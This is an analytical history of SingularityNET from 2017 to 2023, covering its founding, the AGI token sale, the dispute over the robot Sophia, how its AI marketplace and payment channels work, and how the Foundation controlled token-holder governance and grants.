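# SingularityNET from 2017 to 2023: founding, token sale, leadership, governance and spinoffs

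## How SingularityNET was founded and funded in 2017

SingularityNET runs an online marketplace where people, companies and AI programs can buy services from AI programs using its own cryptocurrency. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and several colleagues started it in 2017, with Goertzel as chief executive. They wanted to compete commercially with the AI services that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft rent out over the internet. Far more ambitiously, they hoped that general intelligence would eventually emerge from the network if enough specialised programs could buy services from one another.

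The design uses a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers maintain. The Innovator's *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* explained in October 2017 that these computers process transactions collectively, so no single party controls the record. A token is a unit of value that exists only as an entry in such a record, and people can own, send and trade it. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that makes payments or applies other rules automatically. An AI program could use a smart contract to hire and pay another AI program without a person approving the transfer.

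SingularityNET used Ethereum, an existing blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). Lopes noted in *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the new token followed ERC20, a common format for Ethereum tokens, so holders could exchange it for ether or other ERC20 tokens.

The founders deliberately named the token AGI, the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. This means AI able to learn and reason across most tasks people can do, unlike "narrow" AI, which does one job. The shared name can be confusing. The token, later replaced by AGIX, gave buyers a means of payment and a vote, while general intelligence was a hope for what the network might lead to.

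Goertzel had long worked towards that goal. He earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1990 and later became a leading developer of OpenCog, an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence. By 2017 he was also chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that made the humanlike robot Sophia.

### The founders and their organisations

Goertzel complained to Wired that a few companies were hiring every AI researcher and buying every AI startup, so that "eventually human-level AI will come from these big corporations" (quoted in Motley, 2017, *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*). An open market would give independent developers somewhere else to sell their work. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, he also said that his and Hanson's deepest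 reason for creating the project was their transhumanism, the desire to use advanced technology to change the human condition radically.

In *Sophia is not AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, a podcast conversation with Fridman, Goertzel recalled that he and Hanson met around 2007 at a futurist conference where both were speaking. Hanson had worked as a sculptor and technical consultant at Walt Disney Imagineering. He became SingularityNET's chairman and head of robotics, and brought the robots and the public attention they attracted.

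Simone Giacomelli, who came from the Italian firm Vulpem Ventures, brought blockchain expertise. According to *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis* (Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky, 2017), an assessment for prospective buyers, Vulpem had been building custom blockchains since 2014, had worked directly on Bitcoin's core code and knew how to structure a token sale. The analysis lists Cassio Pennachin as chief technology officer. Pennachin had earlier founded the software companies Vetta Technologies and Vetta Labs.

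Accounts differ on which of these people count as founders. The Innovator named Goertzel, Hanson and Giacomelli. Bitcoin Magazine called the project the brainchild of Goertzel and Hanson but also described Giacomelli as a co-founder. SingularityNET's later About page lists only Goertzel and Hanson as the founding team. The accounts from 2017 deserve more weight, because SingularityNET called Giacomelli a co-founder in its press release on the token sale that December. His absence from the later page looks like a change in how SingularityNET presents its history. None of these accounts names Pennachin as a founder, although he held the top technical post at the start.

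Four organisations stood behind the people. Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, an entry in a directory of blockchain projects, says that they formed the SingularityNET Foundation, the legal body that would build and supervise the network:

- the OpenCog Foundation, which developed the open-source AI framework
- Hanson Robotics, which made the robots
- Novamente, a consultancy that built custom AI software
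- Vulpem, which supplied blockchain engineering

Three of the four organisations, all but Vulpem, belonged to one circle of long-standing collaborators, judging by the careers that Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky describe. Goertzel had been chairman of OpenCog, chief executive of Novamente and chief scientist of Hanson Robotics. Among other early staff, the researcher Linas Vepstas had worked at both OpenCog and Hanson Robotics, and Eddie Monroe had spent nearly eleven years at Novamente.

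That helped the project, since the group had worked together for years and already had AI software to start from. It also makes the list of founding organisations weak evidence of outside endorsement. The same is true of some partners that SingularityNET named just after the sale, in an email to supporters that a reader reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*. The partners included Hanson Robotics, the AGI Society and Humanity+, a transhumanist association. Goertzel chaired the AGI Society and was vice chairman of Humanity+.

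### What buyers were offered

The founders funded the project through a token sale, in which they sold newly created cryptocurrency to the public. Such a sale is also called an initial coin offering (ICO), though SingularityNET preferred "token generation event" (TGE). Buyers in a token sale receive tokens but no shares. Motley reported that holders would be able to use SingularityNET's tokens to pay for AI services on the marketplace and would have a say in how the network was run. Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that the money would serve as a "war chest" against Google and Facebook.

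At the time there was very little to spend the tokens on. The Innovator reported in October 2017 that the founders expected a preliminary version of the network in November and a version for customers in mid-2018. The magazine also said the attraction for early members was that the network would become more valuable as the AI got smarter, which would raise the value of the tokens.

That second attraction matters legally because US courts use the Howey test to decide whether something is a security, and the test depends largely on whether buyers put in money expecting profit from other people's work. Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky judged the AGI token unlikely to count as a security but did not publish their reasoning. The Innovator's description of early membership fits poorly with that judgement, though a magazine's wording would not settle the question. The analysts also noted that the team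 had no legal expert and relied on outside law firms.

SingularityNET used Sophia to announce the sale at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2017. *SingularityNET Announces Details of Token Sale*, which circulated on the blogging site Steemit, later gave the terms. The sale would open on 8 December at about noon New York time. Buyers had to register in advance on a "whitelist", and there was no minimum purchase. SingularityNET would sell a total of 500 million tokens through the public sale and private agreements. It would stop once it had sold them all or raised $36 million, or after 24 days.

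### The sale in December 2017

The sale was planned for 8 December but opened on 21 December. Before anyone could buy, SingularityNET screened registrants using software and manual review, a kind of identity check required by rules against money laundering. According to the organisation's press release, reproduced in FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017), more than 20,000 people registered and 5,000 remained after screening.

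On 21 December, SingularityNET opened a 24-hour token sale to its existing community, limiting each person to 5 ETH. On 22 December it lifted that limit, and the remaining tokens sold out in 66 seconds.

The press release, dated 22 December, left out the first day of the sale. Its headline said that SingularityNET had raised $36 million in 60 seconds, and the text said that the tokens had sold out less than 60 seconds "after opening the sale to the public". Trade outlets repeated this, and Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever?* raised the possibility that it was a record. The missing day matters more than the six-second discrepancy because, by the organisation's own account to its supporters, thousands of people had already bought tokens before the 66 seconds began. The $36 million is therefore the total for the whole sale, and only part of it arrived in that last minute.

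The first day's share of the total is hard to say, because neither the press release nor the email gives separate figures for the two days. Ether traded at around $800 on 21 December, so the 5 ETH allowance was worth about $4,000. If all 5,000 approved people had bought their full allowance, the first day would have raised about $20 million, more than half the total, though actual purchases were presumably smaller. Private agreements may also account for part of the total, since the published terms counted private and public buyers towards the same 500 million tokens.

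Sources also differ on the number of buyers. SingularityNET told supporters that more than 4,000 people took part, while the press release gives 5,000. The likely explanation is that 5,000 people passed the screening and were allowed to buy, and a little over 4,000 of them did.

Registered interest came to $361 million, ten times the $36 million cap. Giacomelli presented the cap as a responsible decision "not to over-capitalize the project". The sale was clearly oversubscribed, but "ten times" is best read as an upper limit. The $361 million includes all 20,000 registrants, who registered before anybody had to pay and most of whom never became eligible. The total averages roughly $18,000 per registrant, whereas the average buyer spent between $7,000 and $9,000. People who expect a sale to be rationed also have a reason to ask for more than they want.

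### Price and division of the tokens

If $36 million bought all 500 million tokens, the average price was 7.2 cents. Individual buyers may have paid more or less, because private buyers in token sales often get a discount. According to the announced terms, the amount left for the public would depend on private sales still under negotiation. The results SingularityNET published afterwards do not include the number of tokens sold to private buyers.

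The 500 million were half of all the tokens that would exist. The table shows the split that Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky reported before the sale, with each share valued at the average price.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the sale | 50% | 500 million | $36.0 million |
| Reward pool | 20% | 200 million | $14.4 million |
| Founders | 18% | 180 million | $13.0 million |
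| The Foundation | 8% | 80 million | $5.8 million |
| Bounties and other campaign support | 4% | 40 million | $2.9 million |

At the sale price, the whole supply was notionally worth $72 million, though the network had no customers yet. The founders' tokens and the reward pool were subject to vesting, or release in stages, which left 62% of the supply available at first. Vesting gives buyers some protection, since founders who cannot sell immediately have a reason to keep working on the project. The founders' full allocation is still more than a third the size of all the buyers' combined.

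SingularityNET published less about how it would spend the money. Its email to supporters has a section headed "Use of TGE Funds", but the section covers the organisation's conversations with regulators and contains no budget. SingularityNET promised a security audit of the sale for early January 2018, and Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNet Partners With Singapore Fintech NR Capital* reported that month that a "compliance audit" was still under way. Goertzel, in a post on his website titled *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, attributed the result to the people who had recently joined him and to six months of work on publicity, fundraising, token design and legal drafting. He said he was delighted to finally have significant funding for his ideas.

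### The dispute over Sophia

Much of the project's publicity involved the robot Sophia, which Motley described as SingularityNET's "Chief Humanoid". Goertzel had shown Sophia to a blockchain audience at the Ethereal Summit in San Francisco while promoting the project. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in October 2017, which brought worldwide coverage and a backlash. A commentary in Fortune (2017) that month argued that sensational robots distract from useful AI and make people fear a robot takeover.

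The more specific complaint was that Sophia's makers let people believe the robot understood what it was saying. Hanson had encouraged this belief. Quartz reports that when Jimmy Fallon asked him on the Tonight Show whether the robot was basically alive, Hanson said it was.

Goertzel was more careful when The Verge put the complaint to him on 10 November, six weeks before the token sale, for *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). He conceded that it was "not ideal" for people to think that Sophia had human-level intelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Sophia (robot)*. He did not regard anything in the robot as artificial general intelligence. But he defended the engineering, and National Geographic quotes him calling the way it combined perception, action and dialogue "absolutely cutting-edge". He also defended the robot's effect on audiences, saying that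 a smiling robot face makes people feel that artificial general intelligence may be close and achievable.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was much harsher. On 4 January 2018, after Business Insider published an interview with Sophia, he wrote on Twitter that the robot was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. He suggested the name "Potemkin AI" and accused Business Insider of complicity in a scam. In a later Facebook post, reported by The Daily Dot, he called Sophia an animatronic puppet with "zero understanding of what it says" and wrote that many people were being deceived.

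In Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, Goertzel replied to LeCun by explaining how the robot worked. Sophia was hardware that ran different programs on different occasions. It ran a "sophisticated chatbot" with journalists, delivered a prewritten script at the United Nations, and sometimes ran OpenCog. Goertzel insisted that he had never claimed it had human-level intelligence, argued that LeCun was unfairly promoting Facebook's own narrow AI as the real kind, and attributed the hostility to jealousy. Analytics India Magazine reports that Hanson defended Sophia as an artwork and a research platform, with uses such as therapy and education.

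LeCun and Goertzel agreed that the robot did not have general intelligence, but they disagreed about whether its presentation misled people. I think most readers would conclude that LeCun has the better argument, given Hanson's answer on television.

LeCun attacked the robot and its press coverage two weeks after the last token sold, too late to warn buyers. The Verge's article could have warned them, since Goertzel's concessions were public well before the sale opened. But buyers may not have needed a robot to persuade them. Crowdfund Insider mentioned another token, Gifto, that had recently sold out in about a minute and raised only slightly less, which suggests that the mood of the market in December 2017 accounted for much of the demand.

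OpenCog was the stronger connection between Sophia and SingularityNET. SingularityNET told supporters it was building its platform on OpenCog technology, and Lopes noted that the project's creators liked to cite Sophia as both a test and a client of their idea. Yet by Goertzel's own description, Sophia ran OpenCog only some of the time, and the interviews that made the robot famous came from a chatbot, so they did not demonstrate the technology that supporters were being asked to fund.

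## What the AI marketplace was meant to deliver and how it worked

The plan promised a marketplace open to any developer, programs that would hire and pay one another, and general intelligence that would emerge from that trade. Keeping one of these promises would be weak evidence that the next was achievable. A busy marketplace for AI services could have been a good business even if it never produced anything more intelligent.

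According to SingularityNET's developer wiki, a service on the marketplace could be a single algorithm or a complete application. The Sociable reported at the launch that the platform was for companies and developers who needed to add AI to their own systems. Ingham, in *Hanson Robotics*, wrote during the token sale that the full marketplace would open by the end of 2018.

The second promise was that AI programs would be able to hire each other. According to the project's white paper, as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine, cryptocurrency would let AI agents "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility". In an example from Lopes, a customer picks a program to detect profanity in news stories. Some of the stories are in foreign languages, so the platform also hires a translation program and pays it from the first program's earnings. The customer doesn't have to arrange the translation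 or know how it works.

### Could trade produce general intelligence?

Goertzel made the case for the third promise at Web Summit. He argued that AI was powerful but narrow, with one program playing Go, another driving a car and another checking for credit card fraud. He proposed letting these programs draw on each other's abilities. In the examples Ingham reports, a Go program that needed geometry would use a geometry program, and a self-driving car that met a strange obstacle would look it up online. Goertzel said connecting all the world's narrow programs would lead to "a greater degree of general intelligence". In an interview around the 2019 launch, he called the platform a "primordial digital ooze out of which intelligence can evolve".

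He seems to have meant "evolve" fairly literally. Goertzel has long thought of a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise patterns in themselves and the world, mutate at random and combine with each other. He gave this account in a 2023 talk, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces at length. A market works in a roughly similar way. Developers add new programs, customers' payments determine which ones survive, and subcontracting combines them into larger systems. If minds work like that, it is reasonable to try to grow one in a market.

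But a program would also have to detect what it lacks and ask for it in terms that another program can use. A Go program can't detect that geometry would help unless somebody builds in that ability. If a developer writes the chain of calls in advance, the developer is doing the clever part and the marketplace is a library of components. A program that could work out the chain itself, on tasks nobody anticipated, would already have much of the general ability that the trade was supposed to produce. This seems to me the main weakness in the argument.

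Customers pay for services such as transcribed speech or labelled photographs, and competition for their money should make those services better and cheaper. That competition would favour general ability only if buyers also regularly paid more for programs that could handle unfamiliar work.

Goertzel said that everything a robot learned would go into an "AI mind cloud" that other robots and phone apps could use. But none of the components described in SingularityNET's wiki pools what the services learn. The components are a registry, a payment contract, software that connects a service to the network, and a website.

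Goertzel had tried something similar before. In the early 1990s he wrote self-organising pattern-recognition programs that led to no practical applications, and he wondered whether they were too small or whether the approach had a fundamental problem. In his Webmind project of the late 1990s, he tried to add scale by running such agents across the internet. By his account the infrastructure of the time was inadequate, and he moved on to a more structured design, the Novamente Cognition Engine. The marketplace returned to the looser idea with newer technology. That made sense if scale had been the obstacle, but better payment technology wouldn't help if loosely connected agents don't organise themselves into a mind.

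### How a purchase works

Keeping the first two promises required a way for strangers to find services and pay very small amounts for them. A developer first lists a service in the registry, a smart contract on Ethereum. Customers can search the registry by organisation, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's published contract code. Details such as the service's network address are stored outside the blockchain in IPFS, a file-storage system that many computers share.

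The AI program runs on an ordinary server alongside the daemon, software that receives each request, checks the payment and passes the request to the program. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* describes the daemon as an adapter for a service that otherwise has no connection to the platform, so a developer can sell an existing program without rewriting it to work with a blockchain.

The tokens go through the Multi-Party Escrow contract, which works as a simple wallet and manages payment channels. In a payment channel, the customer locks up tokens once and then authorises many small payments off the blockchain. Without a channel, a customer would need a blockchain transaction for every call, and the transaction fee could easily exceed the price of the call. SingularityNET documented an earlier design in which customers created and funded a separate "Job" contract with a service before using it.

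The steps below follow *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, a guide in SingularityNET's documentation, but the figures are illustrative. A customer who has deposited tokens in the escrow contract locks 5 of them in a channel and makes 20 calls at 0.1 tokens each.

| Step | Blockchain transaction? | Tokens locked | Total authorised for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer opens the channel | Yes | 5 | 0 |
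| Call 1 | No | 5 | 0.1 |
| Call 2 | No | 5 | 0.2 |
| Call 20 | No | 5 | 2.0 |
| Provider claims 2 tokens and closes the channel | Yes | 0 | Paid in full |

With each call, the customer sends a signed message authorising the provider to take the total owed so far. The daemon checks that the signature is genuine, the amount is right and the channel holds enough tokens. Each message replaces the previous one, so the provider needs only the last. The provider submits it to the contract, which pays the provider 2 tokens and returns 3 to the customer.

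The customer gets the 3 tokens back at that point only if the provider closes the channel. If the provider takes the 2 tokens but keeps the channel open, the other 3 stay locked for future calls. The contract then gives the channel a new serial number so that nobody can cash the old messages again. Once the channel's expiry date passes, the customer can reclaim whatever is left. This protects customers if a provider disappears, but a provider that forgets to claim in time can lose the 2 tokens it has earned.

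The arrangement limits how much either side can lose. A customer who gets a useless answer has spent 0.1 tokens and can stop calling the service. But the contract cannot detect that the answer was useless. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) identifies this as a general limitation of projects that combine AI with cryptocurrency. The blockchain guarantees the movement of tokens, but the AI runs elsewhere, so customers have to trust that the provider ran the computation it was paid for.

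The marketplace website was also less open than the registry behind it. *Built on Cardano* notes that SingularityNET used a centralised copy of the registry, because querying Ethereum was slow and expensive, and that customers searched among pre-approved services. SingularityNET's code listing also refers to "a curated set of Services". Some screening is sensible in a market open to strangers, but it meant that a developer could register a service on the blockchain without it appearing on the website where customers would look for it.

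### Ratings and benefit tasks

Since the payment system could not measure quality, SingularityNET planned to rely on ratings. Customers would rate the services they used, and a developer whose rating fell too low would lose standing on the platform and could lose voting rights. The obvious way to cheat is to open many accounts and use them to praise one supplier. The team's answer was an algorithm called "weighted liquid rank", which gives more weight to raters who have good reputations and spend more.

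*A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (2019) sets out the calculation. In its weighted form, the change in supplier *i*'s reputation in period *t* is

ΔR(i, t) = Σⱼ F(i, j) × Q(i, j) × R(j, t−1)

Here F is the value of what customer *j* bought, Q is the rating that the customer gave, and R(j, t−1) is the customer's own reputation from the previous period. A customer with a reputation of 0.8 who spends 10 tokens and gives the top rating of 1 adds 8 to the sum. A fake account with a reputation of 0.2 that spends 0.1 tokens and gives the same rating adds 0.02, so a scammer would need 400 such accounts to have the same effect. The software then rescales everyone's score to a common range.

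The researchers tested the idea in simulated markets. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) looked for conditions under which honest participants would get fair ratings and protection from scams. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (2022) simulated 1,000 agents trading ten goods over six months, with some agents giving high ratings to a fraudulent supplier. Buyers lost less to scams with the rating system than without it. However, the simulation had at least 50 times as much honest trade as fake trade, as a healthy market might. A marketplace with few real customers would be much easier to manipulate, since a scammer could cheaply match their spending.

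The algorithm reached the stage of working prototype code. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) evaluated it with social network data and a simulated marketplace, but not with real purchases. By 2024 SingularityNET's reputation systems mostly scored people for time spent on community activities, according to its *Decentralization Blueprint*, a review written mainly by members of an elected council. The weighted ratings therefore probably never governed the marketplace, though customers may have had a simpler way to leave ratings.

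SingularityNET planned to reserve a percentage of its tokens to pay for "benefit tasks", which were work for the public good, such as research into curing a disease. Voters would receive a monthly allowance of "benefit votes" to nominate and approve tasks. Any AI program that could do the work and had a high enough rating could then earn the reserved tokens. The scheme would also have needed a reliable way to check the work, which is difficult for medical research.

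There is no sign that SingularityNET built the benefit-task system. The Foundation's later plan for allocating new tokens includes no share for benefit tasks. The closest successor is Deep Funding, a grant programme launched in 2022 in which token holders vote on projects. It pays developers to build things, whereas benefit tasks would have paid AI programs for completing work.

### Releases

The marketplace first ran as an alpha on Kovan, a network for testing Ethereum software without real money. The alpha appears in SingularityNET's contract code without a date, but it must have come before the beta of February 2019. The Cryptonomist reported that the beta would begin as a private test on another test network, Ropsten, and open for public testing on 11 February. On 28 February SingularityNET announced that the beta was live on Ethereum, two months after the date given during the token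 sale for the full marketplace.

Finyear's *SingularityNET launches BETA version of its pioneering AI marketplace* lists gene annotation, image and emotion recognition, object detection and speech recognition among the services on offer. Goertzel warned in the same announcement that the vision would take "considerable time and effort". The Bitcoin Street Journal (2019) republished SingularityNET's announcement of Beta V2 on 9 September 2019. SingularityNET also planned to use some of the same AI tools for the Chinese insurer PICC.

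The marketplace remained in beta through 2023. The *Decentralization Blueprint* still described it as "currently in beta" in 2024, and SingularityNET's developer portal uses the same label. The first promise was therefore partly kept, since the marketplace worked and had real payment software. The technology for the second promise also existed. Mafrur describes SingularityNET as supporting services that call and pay one another autonomously, but gives no figures for how often they did so.

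### How much people used it

No systematic figures seem to be available for the number of services, calls or paying customers, or for revenue, up to the end of 2023. U.Today reported that SingularityNET had shared some performance statistics on Twitter, and attributed the project's growth to the platform's usefulness and adoption. The article began with a one-day rise of 7% in the token's price, which is poor evidence of usefulness or adoption because people can buy the token without using the service it pays for.

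Anyone can reasonably estimate revenue from token payments by adding up the tokens that providers claimed from the escrow contract on Ethereum. The total does not show how many calls were made, since one claim can cover a few calls or thousands. It also does not separate payments by outside customers from those made by the Foundation's own staff when testing services.

The limited evidence suggests that the marketplace was lightly used. In a 2023 interview, The Cryptonomist asked Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, what potential the marketplace realistically had, adding that "at the moment it seems not so busy". Adams replied that it could democratise access to AI and let developers profit from their work without founding a startup or selling to a big company, but did not dispute the remark or mention any customers. Asked next about the bridge that moves tokens between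 Ethereum and Cardano, Adams said that transactions had risen by 68% from 2022 to 2023. The interviewer had asked for statistics only about the bridge, so the contrast proves little by itself, but growth figures for the marketplace would have been the natural reply to the first question.

The *Decentralization Blueprint* is much blunter, describing a platform that lagged behind market needs, was difficult to use and had no formal process for helping developers who got stuck. A technical assessment by the council found "almost no community buy-in". The volunteers who promoted SingularityNET had shown no interest in maintaining or promoting the marketplace, and they had no channel for influencing its development. Some of the main authors had publicly opposed the Foundation in a vote, which might have made them harsher, though one main author was a Foundation employee.

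A marketplace can do well with customers who never join a discussion group, so the findings about developers are more damaging than those about community enthusiasm. Deep Funding referred to the marketplace throughout its application processes, yet some of the projects it funded never listed there. Many of the developers used none of SingularityNET's tools, and they usually took their projects elsewhere after delivering them. If developers who already knew the platform and had received its money didn't think a listing was worth the trouble, those with no connection to SingularityNET had even less reason to list.

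Mafrur's review suggests that the problem extended beyond SingularityNET. A new marketplace needs sellers to attract buyers and buyers to attract sellers, and Mafrur finds that SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, a similar marketplace for data, had attracted only modest use. Many of their offerings differed little from what developers could already get through ordinary web services, sometimes for free. Customers also had to manage a digital wallet and acquire tokens before they could buy anything. Mafrur does describe SingularityNET's adoption as "gradual yet steadily expanding", but two of the examples are Rejuve and NuNet, both SingularityNET spinoffs.

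Decentralization was supposed to justify this inconvenience. But at the launch in 2019, according to The Sociable's account of Goertzel's interview, the blockchain was not yet crucial and would become critical once more powerful AI emerged. That may be right about the long run, but it gave a company that needed speech recognition in 2019 very little reason to choose SingularityNET over Amazon or Google.

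### A new role for the platform

By October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues were describing a different route to general intelligence, called OpenCog Hyperon. Its developers intend this redesign of the older OpenCog software to become generally intelligent through its own learning and human teaching. They argue that human-level intelligence has many interdependent parts and will "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", among which they include large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In the Cryptonomist interview, Adams said Hyperon aimed to integrate many types of narrow AI into one system. The marketplace was supposed to achieve something similar through trade, but with Hyperon, researchers would design the integration.

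Hyperon's developers plan to run it across decentralised computers, using SingularityNET's network as the infrastructure and a distributed version of Atomspace, Hyperon's store of knowledge. They also want to translate programs from MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, into Rholang, a language made for blockchain systems, so that the programs run quickly and securely on such a network.

This addresses the main weakness in the 2017 argument, which relied on narrow programs to organise themselves. It also makes the marketplace less important. Goertzel's lasting reason for decentralization, which he traces to the 1990s, is to keep early general AI out of the hands of "centralized entities with narrow goals". A network could serve that purpose without selling AI services such as image recognition, if someone else funded it.

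## Who ran the Foundation and what token holders could decide

The SingularityNET Foundation paid for much of its work with tokens from its own treasury, so whoever controlled the treasury largely decided what the project built. The founders had told buyers in 2017 that token holders would have a say in running the network. Holders could vote, but the Foundation chose the questions and kept control of the treasury.

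### The executives and the board

Goertzel was chief executive from the start through 2023, but he always held other jobs too. Alongside his roles at Hanson Robotics and OpenCog, he at one point chaired both Humanity+ and the Decentralized AI Alliance, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Ben Goertzel*.

The people around him changed more. Cassio Pennachin was chief technology officer at the time of the token sale. By April 2023, Sergey Shalyapin held the post, according to announcements SingularityNET (2023) posted on its Telegram channel. It is unclear when the handover took place or when Simone Giacomelli, the third co-founder named in 2017, left. The finance chief is also hard to identify. Essential Cardano's *SingularityDAO standard for a dapp project decentralized governance* lists Mario Casiraghi and Marcello Mari among SingularityNET's key figures but does not give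 their posts.

Janet Adams joined in 2021 after a career in banking risk and technology, and became chief operating officer. Her operations report for the first quarter of 2023 covered the development roadmap, staffing, partnerships and decentralization. She also answered questions from the public and, like Shalyapin, was co-chief executive of the spinoff Zarqa.

David Hanson was chairman in 2017, but there is little information about the board after that. SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, the 2024 governance review of more than 90 pages, mentions that the Foundation has board members but does not name them or explain what they decide.

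The Foundation was based in the Netherlands until it began moving to Switzerland in 2024. A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has a board but no shareholders or members who could vote the board out, so buying a token did not give anyone a shareholder's power to replace Goertzel. The Blueprint lists token holders among the Foundation's "members", alongside directors, employees and contractors, but it uses the word loosely. The council members who wrote most of it admitted that they lacked the legal experience to advise on the Foundation's structure.

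### The voting timetable

SingularityNET published a second white paper in February 2019 (SingularityNET, 2019). According to the Blueprint, the paper set out a timetable for giving token holders more power, with one vote per token.

| Period | What holders would vote on | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Minor changes | 51% |
| Years 3 and 4 | Major changes | 51% |
| Year 5 | Major changes | 65% |

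If the count began with the white paper, the fifth year started in February 2023. When the Foundation writes every proposal, the higher threshold in that year helps holders who oppose a change, since they need only a little over 35% of the votes to block it.

According to Built on Cardano, however, token holders would make most major decisions from the early phases, while the Foundation provided "high-level stewardship" and day-to-day management. The staged timetable is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and the council members who reported it had studied the organisation's governance for months.

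The accounts also differ on whether reputation would affect voting. Under the original marketplace plan, a developer with a poor rating could lose voting rights. In practice, each token carried one vote on strategic questions. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* confirms that the Foundation still used this rule in April 2024. Reputation changed the weight of a vote only in the grant programme, Deep Funding.

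The timetable reported in the Blueprint includes no formal veto for the Foundation. The Foundation had little need for one, because only it could start a vote and it treated at least one important result as advisory.

### The Phase 2 plan

That advisory vote was on the Phase 2 plan. In October 2020 the Foundation announced that it intended to move to Cardano, a rival blockchain, because Ethereum was slow and costly. It then asked holders to approve the plan, which combined the move with a series of new tokens and further decentralization of governance. AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano* reports that more than 90% voted in favour.

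The article gives the support as "187,794,269 members". This must be a count of tokens, since SingularityNET had far fewer than 188 million members. There were 1 billion AGI tokens in total, so holders voted with about a fifth of the supply. The share of tokens then in circulation would have been higher.

When only a fifth of the supply votes, insiders can decide the outcome. The 2017 split had assigned 260 million tokens to the founders and the Foundation, more than the total cast in the Phase 2 vote. The founders may have sold some of theirs by then, and there is no public breakdown of who voted. But the Blueprint, written by council members, warned that the Foundation held enough tokens to control the result of any vote it called.

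Goertzel told holders that the Cardano token would exist alongside the Ethereum one and that they could swap them at a one-to-one rate. In 2021 the Foundation replaced AGI with AGIX, which later ran on both blockchains.

The plan appears to have doubled the supply from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens. The later terms for merging AGIX with two other currencies support this total. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* gives the merged token's supply as 2.63 billion. Fetch.ai's existing tokens accounted for about 1.15 billion of these and Ocean Protocol's for about 0.61 billion, leaving 867 million for AGIX holders. At the published rate of 0.43335 new tokens per AGIX, that corresponds to 2 billion AGIX.

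The Foundation would release the new tokens monthly, in decreasing amounts, and divide them in fixed proportions. The last column assumes the full billion.

| Recipient | Share | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | 50% | 500 million |
| Deep Funding | 30% | 300 million |
| Liquidity, to make the token easier to trade | 5% | 50 million |
| Loyalty rewards | 5% | 50 million |
| Reputation | 3% | 30 million |
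| Staking, which rewards holders for locking up tokens | 3% | 30 million |
| SophiaDAO, a project built around the robot Sophia | 2.5% | 25 million |
| Supervisory Council | 1.5% | 15 million |

A third of the Supervisory Council's share, or 0.5% of the new tokens, went to the Ambassador Program, a volunteer group that promotes SingularityNET.

The Foundation received half of the new tokens. The Blueprint reports that it also signed for the Deep Funding, liquidity, loyalty, reputation and Supervisory Council wallets, and approved individual expenses from them. Together, these wallets and the Foundation's own half accounted for 94.5% of the new tokens. The programmes could not vote with the tokens allocated to them. Even the council members were unsure whether anyone outside the Foundation could propose changing the percentages.

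### Deep Funding

Token holders made decisions most regularly through Deep Funding, a grant program the Foundation launched in mid-2022. The Foundation offered more money in each main round than in the last. Its staff set the total budget, and it wrote the requests for proposals or chose who would write them. Community reviewers then checked that applications met the criteria, and token holders rated the proposals. The Foundation signed the contracts and released the money as each project reached its milestones.

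The ratings used a form of quadratic voting, which reduces the advantage of large holders. In the usual version, a vote's weight grows with the square root of the tokens behind it, so someone with 1 million tokens has 100 times the weight of someone with 100 tokens, instead of 10,000 times. A large holder can still gain weight by splitting tokens among several wallets and posing as several people. Deep Funding's *Reputation & Voting Weight System*, a later design, includes identity checks, which would make this harder.

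Deep Funding also adjusted votes using a reputation score, which the contractor Photrek calculated from people's activity on the voting platform. Because more time on the platform raised the score, an expert who gave one excellent assessment could count for less than a regular who clicked through everything. Regulars could also use their extra weight to support their own proposals.

Few people voted. The Blueprint says that about 100 wallets took part and that most probably belonged to teams competing for the grants. If so, the applicants, rather than token holders in general, largely decided who received them.

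### The Ambassador Program

Active token holders set up the Ambassador Program in 2022, and anyone could join, with or without tokens. SingularityNET Ambassadors' *Principles and Assumptions* calls for governance to be kept separate from tradable tokens. A volunteer who had taken part for 12 hours and spent 6 hours on completed tasks could become a "core contributor", with one vote on the programme's rules and budget. Working groups proposed quarterly budgets, and the core contributors accepted or rejected them.

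This was the most democratic part of SingularityNET, and the council members praised how it handled disagreement. But its budget was tiny, and its members had no authority over the Foundation. The small budget also gave volunteers a reason not to recruit others, since each new volunteer meant less money for the existing ones.

### The Supervisory Council

The Supervisory Council was supposed to represent all token holders. An earlier council included David Orban and Penny Wong, who answered questions about its replacement in May 2023. That spring the Foundation held a governance summit and invited comments on what the new council should do. Participants in a community call discussed the voting method and council members' responsibilities, pay and length of service.

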